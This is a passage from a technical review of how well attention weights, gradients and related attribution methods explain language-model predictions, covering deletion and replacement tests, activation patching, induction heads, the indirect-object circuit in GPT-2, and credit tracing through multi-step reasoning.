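Replacement preserves the length of the text, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive". It can also add misleading evidence, because the exclusion list is imperfect. For the news dataset, the list excluded no words, so the replacements could include topic words. Neither test is therefore a neutral standard for judging the other.

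The test also measures only sufficiency. An explanation can win by including just one of several words that would each be enough on their own. And because the higher score wins, a set of words that raised the score to 0.95 would rank above one that kept it at the original 0.78.

### How often the verdict changes

Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradient explanations on seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used 500 examples from each of four English datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), inference between sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). Each explanation selected the top 20% of tokens.

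The attention scores are averages over every layer and head, so they include heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of its meaning. We can learn little from them about whether a particular head would give a better explanation. The gradient method is different from integrated gradients, which Basu and Chakraborty list separately in their tests on BERT. They left integrated gradients out for models with at least 7 billion parameters because it needed too much memory.

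They treat a win rate of at least 55% as positive evidence for an explanation. For attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across this line in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
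| Llama 3.1 8B, full reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |

Three of these changes are less than nine points, and the verdict stayed the same in the other 23 combinations. For Llama 3.2 on inference, the gradient's win rate was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B on inference were also almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. The choice between deletion and replacement therefore does not always matter, but it can change the conclusion. Someone who used only deletion could conclude that attention and gradients were about equally good, while someone who used only replacement could conclude that attention was worse than random.

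Neither deletion nor replacement consistently gives attention a higher win rate. On the three datasets of short texts, attention's win rate was higher with deletion in 14 of 21 cases. On full reviews, it was higher with replacement for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while replacement at least preserves its length.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50% (4 for attention and 14 for gradients), meaning that the selected words usually preserved the prediction less well than random words did. In the clearest examples, from Llama 3.1, the gradient had a win rate of 0% and ranked the opening "a" highest in sentences full of words like "gorgeous" and "heartfelt".

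However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals for other results extend about two to six points either way, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random. A score without a random comparison would have hidden even the clear failures, since it would show only that the output changed.

Attention had a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28 deletion comparisons. This is better evidence for attention than most of the 2019 experiments provide, but the win rates depend on details that have little to do with explanation. Rewording the prompt changed attention's win rate for GPT-2 on review sentences from 73% to 43%. On German text, GPT-2's gradient did better than attention when the test kept 10% of the words (54.5% against 47.2%) and much worse when it kept half (42.0% against 66.6%).

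On French reviews, GPT-2's attention has a win rate of 15.8% in the main results but 49.0% in the check on how many words to keep, although both figures are for 20% of the words. This gap is large and unexplained, so it is unwise to rely on any single win rate.

### Words that people would choose

The e-SNLI dataset includes words that people marked as evidence for the correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty compared these with the words selected by each explanation, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. If each set has four words and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33.

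For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, this overlap did not predict the win rate for either attention or gradients, with all correlations between −0.04 and 0.04. About 400 examples per model were probably enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 or more, but not necessarily a smaller one. An explanation that selects sensible words is therefore not noticeably more likely to pass the test, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

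This result is to be expected for GPT-2, which got only 31% to 34% of the inference questions right in a separate check with different prompts. Guessing among three answers would get about 33% right, and human evidence for the correct answer is little help in explaining how a model guesses. Attention still had a win rate of 95.5% with one of those prompts, so an explanation can be faithful even when the model can't do the task.

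### Words that support and words that oppose

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports a prediction or counts against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a negative review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Attention can highlight both phrases, so a reader may think both led to the negative prediction.

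Liu and colleagues test whether scores have the right sign by removing the word or image region with the largest score. If that score is positive, the model's confidence should fall. If removing "good" instead raises the confidence in "negative" from 0.8 to 0.9, then "good" was lowering that confidence, and a positive score for it has the wrong sign. They average the results over three ways of removing the item: deleting it, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a mask.

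The table shows how often the top-ranked item had the wrong sign. The gradient here measures how the output responds to each attention weight.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

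Attention alone does only slightly better than chance. Its scores have the wrong sign 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of positive scores if removing an item were equally likely to raise or lower confidence.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign of the gradient. But the scores in the last row, which are all positive like attention weights, do at least as well as the scores that use only the sign. They must do so by ranking a different word first, one that does support the prediction. Finding the right word therefore matters as much as knowing whether it supports or opposes the prediction.

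Integrated gradients can give negative scores, but it also got the sign wrong in 4% of cases for one model that answers questions about images and in 23% for a convolutional network with attention. Adding layers to the text models generally made sign errors more common for almost every method. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images, so the error rates they found may not apply to language models.

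Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests largely fail to detect these errors. In a transformer that answers questions about images, explanations with and without a sign error got very similar scores. Both tests remove many items at once, so the effects of other items can hide a top-ranked item that shifts the prediction in the wrong direction.

Attention weights have no plus or minus sign, so attention alone can't separate the words that made a review's classification negative from those that pushed it toward positive. This wouldn't mislead someone who reads attention only as evidence that a word was involved, but most people who ask why a review was classified as negative want to know which words made it negative.

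### Why agreement between methods proves little

Researchers can compare explanations with each other without changing the text, as Jain and Wallace did when they correlated attention with gradients. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended their 2021 study, which had found little agreement between methods. They used DistilBERT on two sets of film reviews and three tasks that compare pairs of sentences or questions.

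The table gives some of their average correlations, measured with Kendall's $\tau$. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on many altered versions of a text. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, and Grad-SHAP does this with integrated gradients.

| Methods compared | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout and integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
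| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.05 means that two methods put only about 53% of word pairs in the same order. Attention rollout therefore disagrees with integrated gradients, but so does LIME, and even two approximations of the same SHAP values hardly agree. The only two methods in the table that agree strongly share most of their calculations, so they could easily have the same errors.

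Low correlations can also exaggerate how much the methods disagree. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including words that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues add that there may be no single correct ranking. For example, if two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which should rank first.

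They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, rather than measuring agreement. This may help users choose an explanation they can follow, but it can't show whether the explanation is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with human evidence suggests that intuition would be a poor guide to faithfulness.

### Controlling how much text remains

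Some newer tests use each word's score as its probability of staying in the text, instead of a fixed cutoff, and replace the vectors of removed words with zeros. This favors methods that give higher scores, because more words stay. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this bias on IMDb reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and attention kept 17. Random scores also had a higher sufficiency, which is better in this version of the test, at 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.052 for attention.

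The remedy is to raise each method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen target. If a three-word text has scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36, which lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.51 without changing how the words rank. The researchers repeated the test with targets from 5% to 95% and averaged the results. For each target, they measured how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed, not just the probability of one label.

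With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. But the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the text. The test can't show whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words to understand the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

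Replacing vectors with zeros also creates inputs the model was never trained on, so this correction removes only one source of bias. The model's attention can also shift elsewhere when words are missing. Another version of the test separated out this effect by holding the attention weights at their original values.

### Integrated gradients against attention

The same study is one of the few that compare integrated gradients directly with attention on language models. It used three classification datasets and two that require the model to write text. The attention scores came from the last layer only. These are the average results:

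| Measure (higher is better) | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, one model | 0.493 | 0.504 |
| Comprehensiveness, same model | 0.768 | 0.864 |
| Sufficiency, other model | 0.461 | 0.458 |
| Comprehensiveness, other model | 0.507 | 0.499 |

Integrated gradients is ahead on one model and about level on the other. Its one large lead, in comprehensiveness, comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, attention would lead slightly, 0.567 to 0.542. The researchers approximated the integral with only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so a more accurate calculation might have improved the scores for integrated gradients.

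Basu and Chakraborty compared the two methods on BERT. Higher scores again mean that the selected words preserved more of the prediction:

| Dataset | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, review sentences | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI, inference | 0.352 | 0.406 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| MultiRC, questions about passages | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| IMDB, full reviews | 0.385 | 0.149 |

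Integrated gradients did better on the two datasets of short texts and much worse on full film reviews, where the plain gradient scored best, at 0.519. The difference on BoolQ is too small to matter. The results for integrated gradients on models like BERT are strong on only some of the datasets, although Basu and Chakraborty describe them as strong without that qualification.

Eggen and colleagues' study of BERT is less favorable to attention. Explanations based only on attention weights did notably worse than SHAP and than explanations that combined attention with gradients. They removed words by masking them, tested on film reviews and news topics, and compared several ways of turning the weights into word scores, but didn't include integrated gradients. Combining attention with gradients also reduced the sign errors that Liu and colleagues measured, so two different tests support it over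 attention alone.

Integrated gradients has a stronger theoretical basis than attention for measuring the influence of input words, but these experiments don't show that it is consistently better at finding the important ones. Enguehard's tests on DistilBERT suggest that the choice of reference input could matter as much as the choice of method.

### Training a model on the inputs used to test it

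Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B at the company Guide Labs, propose changing the model instead of looking for a better test. They require two things of a faithful explanation. The first is agreement, which means that its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input:

$$|\text{observed change} - \text{predicted change}| \le \xi$$

where the changes are in the output logit and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. The other is validity, which means that the model's training included changes of that kind. They call such changes training-supported interventions.

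Deleting words usually fails the validity requirement, because models are ordinarily trained on complete texts. Steerling-8B's masked training is meant to satisfy this requirement, and includes texts with anywhere from one word to nearly every word missing.

A valid score can still fail to predict the effect of some changes to the input. Steerling-8B's score for a word is the effect of masking that word, so it must predict that effect, but it may not predict the effect of masking several words together. Suppose that either "waste" or "boring" is enough to keep a logit at 5, and that the logit falls to 2 if both are masked. Each word gets a score of 0, so the scores predict no change from masking both, but the logit falls by 3.

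Masking a word also may not remove all the information it carried. If "waste" is masked in "a waste of time", a model trained to fill gaps can probably guess the missing word and still predict a negative review. The low score would correctly show that the model could make the prediction without the word, but not whether it used the word when it was there.

Developers can also fine-tune an existing model on altered texts before testing its explanations, as a method called F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a modified model instead of the one people use. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because the model people use was itself trained with masking, but this doesn't help someone explain a model trained only on complete texts.

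## Testing attention by changing the model's internal computation

Deleting a word from a text affects every attention head, so it can't show whether a particular head mattered. To find out, researchers keep the text the same and change what the head does while the model runs.

### Removing a head

The simplest intervention is to replace a head's output with zeros and run the rest of the model as usual. If the answer gets worse, the model relied on something in that output. But later layers may depend on the head's typical output even when it contains nothing specific to the text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. This removes what varies between sentences and keeps the rest.

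Removing an attention head doesn't show which information it contributed, because everything the head carried is lost at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An important head might carry the information that the text is in English, that it concerns a location or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

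### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, which lets researchers change the landmark and keep everything else the same. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the altered prompt).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
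3. Run it on the altered prompt, but replace one head's output with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for the other heads.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. The share recovered is

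$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

Copying this one output therefore restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, similarly rescales its attention head scores to keep them between 0 and 1.

The choice of measure can affect which parts of the model look important. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching feed-forward networks at the last token of a subject's name had a relatively larger effect on probability than on the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but they recommend checking the two logits separately because the difference can also mislead. If a patch only damages the model so that "Rome" and "Paris" get equal logits, the difference rises from −1 to 0, which counts as 25% recovery even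 though the patch restored no information about the Colosseum.

Researchers can also copy a value from the altered run into the clean one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) does this and reports the fraction of the logit difference that disappears. Copying in one direction can show that a head matters when copying in the other does not. If the model needs both of two heads, corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the correct answer, but restoring only one in the altered run doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

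### Pushing attention towards function words

Patching a head's output changes the combined effect of its attention weights and value vectors. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed only the weights. They tested whether giving more attention to function words, in which they include articles, prepositions and punctuation, would help a model use earlier text. They added a bias to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head of every layer. The largest bias, 2, multiplies a word's exponentiated score by about 7.4.

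With this bias, they report that attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B. The effects on the models were small or uncertain:

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3B | 2 | Possible harm, up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances and 1.53 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

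The points are percentage points of "degradation", which the paper defines for attention weights but not for predictions, so it's hard to say how large these effects are. The models are also small, and two runs are very few. The greatest harm in LLaMA-3B came with a bias of only 0.1, which multiplies the exponentials by about 1.1, so that harm could easily be noise.

Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the lack of improvement matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. The size of the shift is also puzzling, because if function words had 30% of a head's attention, a bias of 2 should raise their share to about 76%, an increase far larger than 24%. The starting value for OPT-1.3B matches the average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function words.

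They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests the opposite. Between five and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in LLaMA-1B. OPT-1.3B, whose attention fell less, also ranked the right name above three wrong ones more often, 84% of the time compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-1B. We would expect this if average attention did matter, though two models are too few to settle the question.

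Even taken at face value, the results count only against average attention and don't rule out a role for individual heads. The bias takes attention away from names and other content words in heads that rely on them, so a gain in one head could cancel a loss in another. An average also hides large changes in single heads. If one of GPT-2's 144 heads raises its weight on a word from 0.1 to 0.8, the average over all heads rises by less than 0.005. Dangal and Shakya recommend studying individual heads and using activation patching.

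### Induction heads

The induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, is the best-known example of a head with a clear role. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and argues that these heads play a major part in how models of all sizes learn from their prompts.

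Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again. At "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records that it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys at positions that follow an "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally". The value vector from "Sally" then carries information about the name to the second "Aunt", where it raises the logit of "Sally". The large attention weight on "Sally" therefore depends on information that another head moved there.

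*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the outputs of all induction heads with zeros. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, so the drop wasn't just a result of how many heads were removed. The task used artificial token sequences, and predictions on ordinary text may depend less on induction heads.

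In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that changes along just three dimensions of its parameter space accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copies in the same way as an ordinary induction head, except that its queries and keys match rhyming sounds instead of identical tokens. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and promotes another line break.

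### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues combined attention patterns, value pathways and interventions to explain how GPT-2 small predicts the name that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. They found 26 heads that do most of this work, including:

- duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated;
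- S-inhibition heads, which attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and change the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John";
- name mover heads, which attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To see what these heads output when they attend to a name, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for names through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

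Two other heads would look like name movers on an attention heat map, but they lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads may help the model avoid being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers used path patching to find out what controlled the name movers' attention. This method changes a head's effect on one later component but not on the others. They replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then gave more attention to "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference between the names fell. This experiment provides much stronger evidence than a large attention weight on "Mary", because it shows how the weights arise and what happens when they change.

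When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance. They left the feed-forward networks in place, and the model could not do the task when all but the first were removed. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference but left out heads that the model can use, so matching the model's normal performance doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

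The larger circuit also failed a harder test, in which the researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a third "John" instead did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

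### When other heads compensate

Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, had started to copy "Mary" instead. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned to do this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network.

A removal test alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, although they normally supply the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which this kind of compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head contributes 2 to the logit difference and other heads add 1.4 after it is removed, the measured drop is only 0.6.

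A small drop therefore shows that the model can manage without a head, not that it wasn't using it.

### Integrated gradients as an approximation to patching

Patching every connection in a large model takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the estimate for a component $c$ as

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

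Here $a_c$ is the component's output, $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the altered input and $L$ is the measure of performance. If the component's output is a single number that changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that a version of this method can score all the connections between components with just two forward passes and one backward pass.

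The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with actual patching and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. On average, they were about twice as large as the real effects.

Estimates can also be too small. As with input words, the gradient can be near zero where the output has levelled off, so a head that matters can get a score near zero.

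"Have Faith in Faithfulness" therefore proposes averaging the gradient along a path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. On many tasks, the circuits found this way reproduced the model's behavior better than those found with a single gradient, although actual patching sometimes found even better ones.

An altered sentence is also a more natural reference input than a vector of zeros. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the path is a straight line between the embeddings of the two inputs, so most points along it still don't correspond to real sentences. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to find the connections that make models overstate their confidence. Such results need checking with real interventions, because the scores only estimate the effects of those interventions.

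### Explaining where a head attends

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what information made it attend to a particular position. Researchers have tried to identify that information by breaking the model's internal vectors into learned features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts such as "the name of an aunt or uncle".

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use such features to draw attribution graphs, which show how tokens and features affect one another and the output for a given prompt. They replace the model's feed-forward networks with a trained substitute in which only a few features are active at a time. With the substitute, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded the easiest prompts. To study a single prompt, they add back the substitute's errors so that the output matches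 the original model's exactly. The mechanism could still differ, so they also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agree, with some exceptions.

These graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows little more than that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output.

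Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, try to fill this gap with a strategy that earlier papers had explored in less depth. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If each of these is a sum of contributions from features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_f \sum_g q_i^{(f)} \cdot k_j^{(g)}$$

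where $q_i^{(f)}$ is the contribution of feature $f$ to the query and $k_j^{(g)}$ is the contribution of feature $g$ to the key. The full calculation also includes bias and error terms.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The intervention did not change the heads' value vectors at "Sally", so the result is good evidence that these heads' attention affected the answer.

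They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they kept the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate by starting to attend to "Sally".

The method explains a position's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. A score of 5 produces a weight near 1 if all the other scores are far lower, but only 0.12 if one other position has a score of 7. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions, but have no automatic way to find the features that made those scores low.

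*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with this competition by applying integrated gradients to the attention weight itself. The method divides credit for a head's weight among signals from earlier parts of the model, then removes the highest-scoring signals until the weight falls below a threshold.

They used this method to revisit a name mover head in GPT-2 and found that the signals that make it attend to the correct name depend on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head responded to a signal marking "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, it responded to broader cues about sentence structure.

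These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them and another judged whether they fit. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward network to produce a signal.

A label that fits a head on one task may not describe what it does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had identified as measuring line width. They examined its attention across a broad range of texts and found that it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words.

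The word that gets the most attention may not be the source of the information a head is using. In another example from Luger and colleagues, a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A heat map would highlight "a", although the head was responding to information from the charity's name.

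## What these measures show about multi-step reasoning

Each of these measures explains a single prediction in terms of the text before it. A model that reasons step by step makes hundreds or thousands of predictions, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Its final answer may depend mostly on a step it has just written, with the question affecting the answer only through that step.

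Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 2 boxes with 2 pens in each. How many pens does he have?" The model writes "The boxes hold 4 pens" and then answers "4". An attribution method gives the written step 0.9 of the credit for the answer and gives the sentence about the boxes 0.1. When we explain the written step in the same way, the sentence about the boxes gets 0.8 and the question gets 0.2. The total credit for the sentence about the boxes is then

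$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

and the question gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Someone who looked only at the direct credit would see 0.1 and 0, and might conclude that the model had hardly used the prompt.

### Following credit through the written steps

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a general method called CAGE. Earlier methods explained each sentence of the chosen output, threw away any credit that went to generated text and added up the rest. CAGE keeps that credit and traces it back to the prompt:

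1. A base attribution method scores how much each earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, contributed to each sentence the model wrote.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the scores for each written sentence add up to one.
3. It multiplies the scores along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer and adds up the paths.

If $A$ is the table of rescaled scores, the totals are

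$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the direct credit, the second is the credit that passes through one written sentence, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to repeat three of nine facts from Wikipedia. Another used arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The third, MorehopQA, consists of questions that require combining several facts from a passage and then taking a further step, such as counting the letters in a film director's first name.

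Coverage, measured on the arithmetic problems, is the fraction of the real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. The table shows the results averaged over the four models.

| Base attribution method | Answer's direct credit only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.388 |
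| Blank out a sentence, measure the change in all next-token probabilities | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| Blank out a sentence, measure the fall in the output's log probability | 0.230 | 0.431 |
| Replace a sentence with another model's guesses | 0.252 | 0.451 |

Walker and Ewetz report an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%, but most of the improvement came from the last two methods. The gains for integrated gradients were small, and all three cases in which CAGE lowered coverage involved that method.

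Coverage is also a questionable standard because it makes sense only if the model relied about equally on every real sentence. If the model used just one sentence, a method that correctly identified it would score badly. Coverage favors methods that spread credit evenly, which adding up many paths tends to do.

The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz blanked out prompt sentences, starting with those with the most credit, and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct credit in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the task and models. Some of the differences were tiny, such as a score of 0.184 instead of 0.185.

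### What multiplying the scores assumes

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 assumes that the answer used a representative part of the written step. Suppose the model had written "Tom bought the boxes on Monday at the shop near the station, and they hold 4 pens." Most of the words in this step come from a prompt sentence about the shopping trip, so that sentence might get 0.8 of the step's credit. If the step gets 0.9 of the answer's credit, the sentence about the shopping trip gets 0.72, although the answer used only the number 4 from the step.

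CAGE also discards evidence against a sentence or an answer by setting negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the totals flip signs and grow out of control. This is a good practical reason to remove them, but the resulting graph can't show a step that made the answer less likely. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead applies integrated gradients to long reasoning and adds up the absolute values in each segment, because a segment with negative scores may be a failed attempt that guided the model towards the solution.

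Both methods also treat the written text as fixed. If Tom had 3 boxes, the model would write a different step, and might choose a different way of solving the problem. Credit calculated on the original text doesn't account for that change. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not an account of the model's internal computation, which seems right.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) likewise adds up credit from direct and indirect paths in models that reason about images, so its totals also depend on whether credit can be multiplied along a path.

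### Attention between reasoning sentences

Using attention to look for important steps takes less computation than resampling, a more direct test. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 20 responses that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to ten difficult mathematics problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

To test a sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the second set began with a new sentence in its place. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning, and measured how much the distribution of final answers differed from that of the first set.

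In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning initially led toward 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after that sentence, there was no benefit, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

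The choice of test also changed which kinds of sentences looked important. Planning and reconsidering mattered most under resampling, and calculations mattered most when the model had to answer immediately. Both results make sense because a plan determines which calculation the model will do, and the calculation supplies the number.

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for receiver heads, their term for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that got more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences under resampling, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in the model's later predictions. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling effects, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

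These correlations are too weak for attention to replace resampling. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations for blocked attention substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking is meant to exclude. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention creates conditions that did not occur in training.

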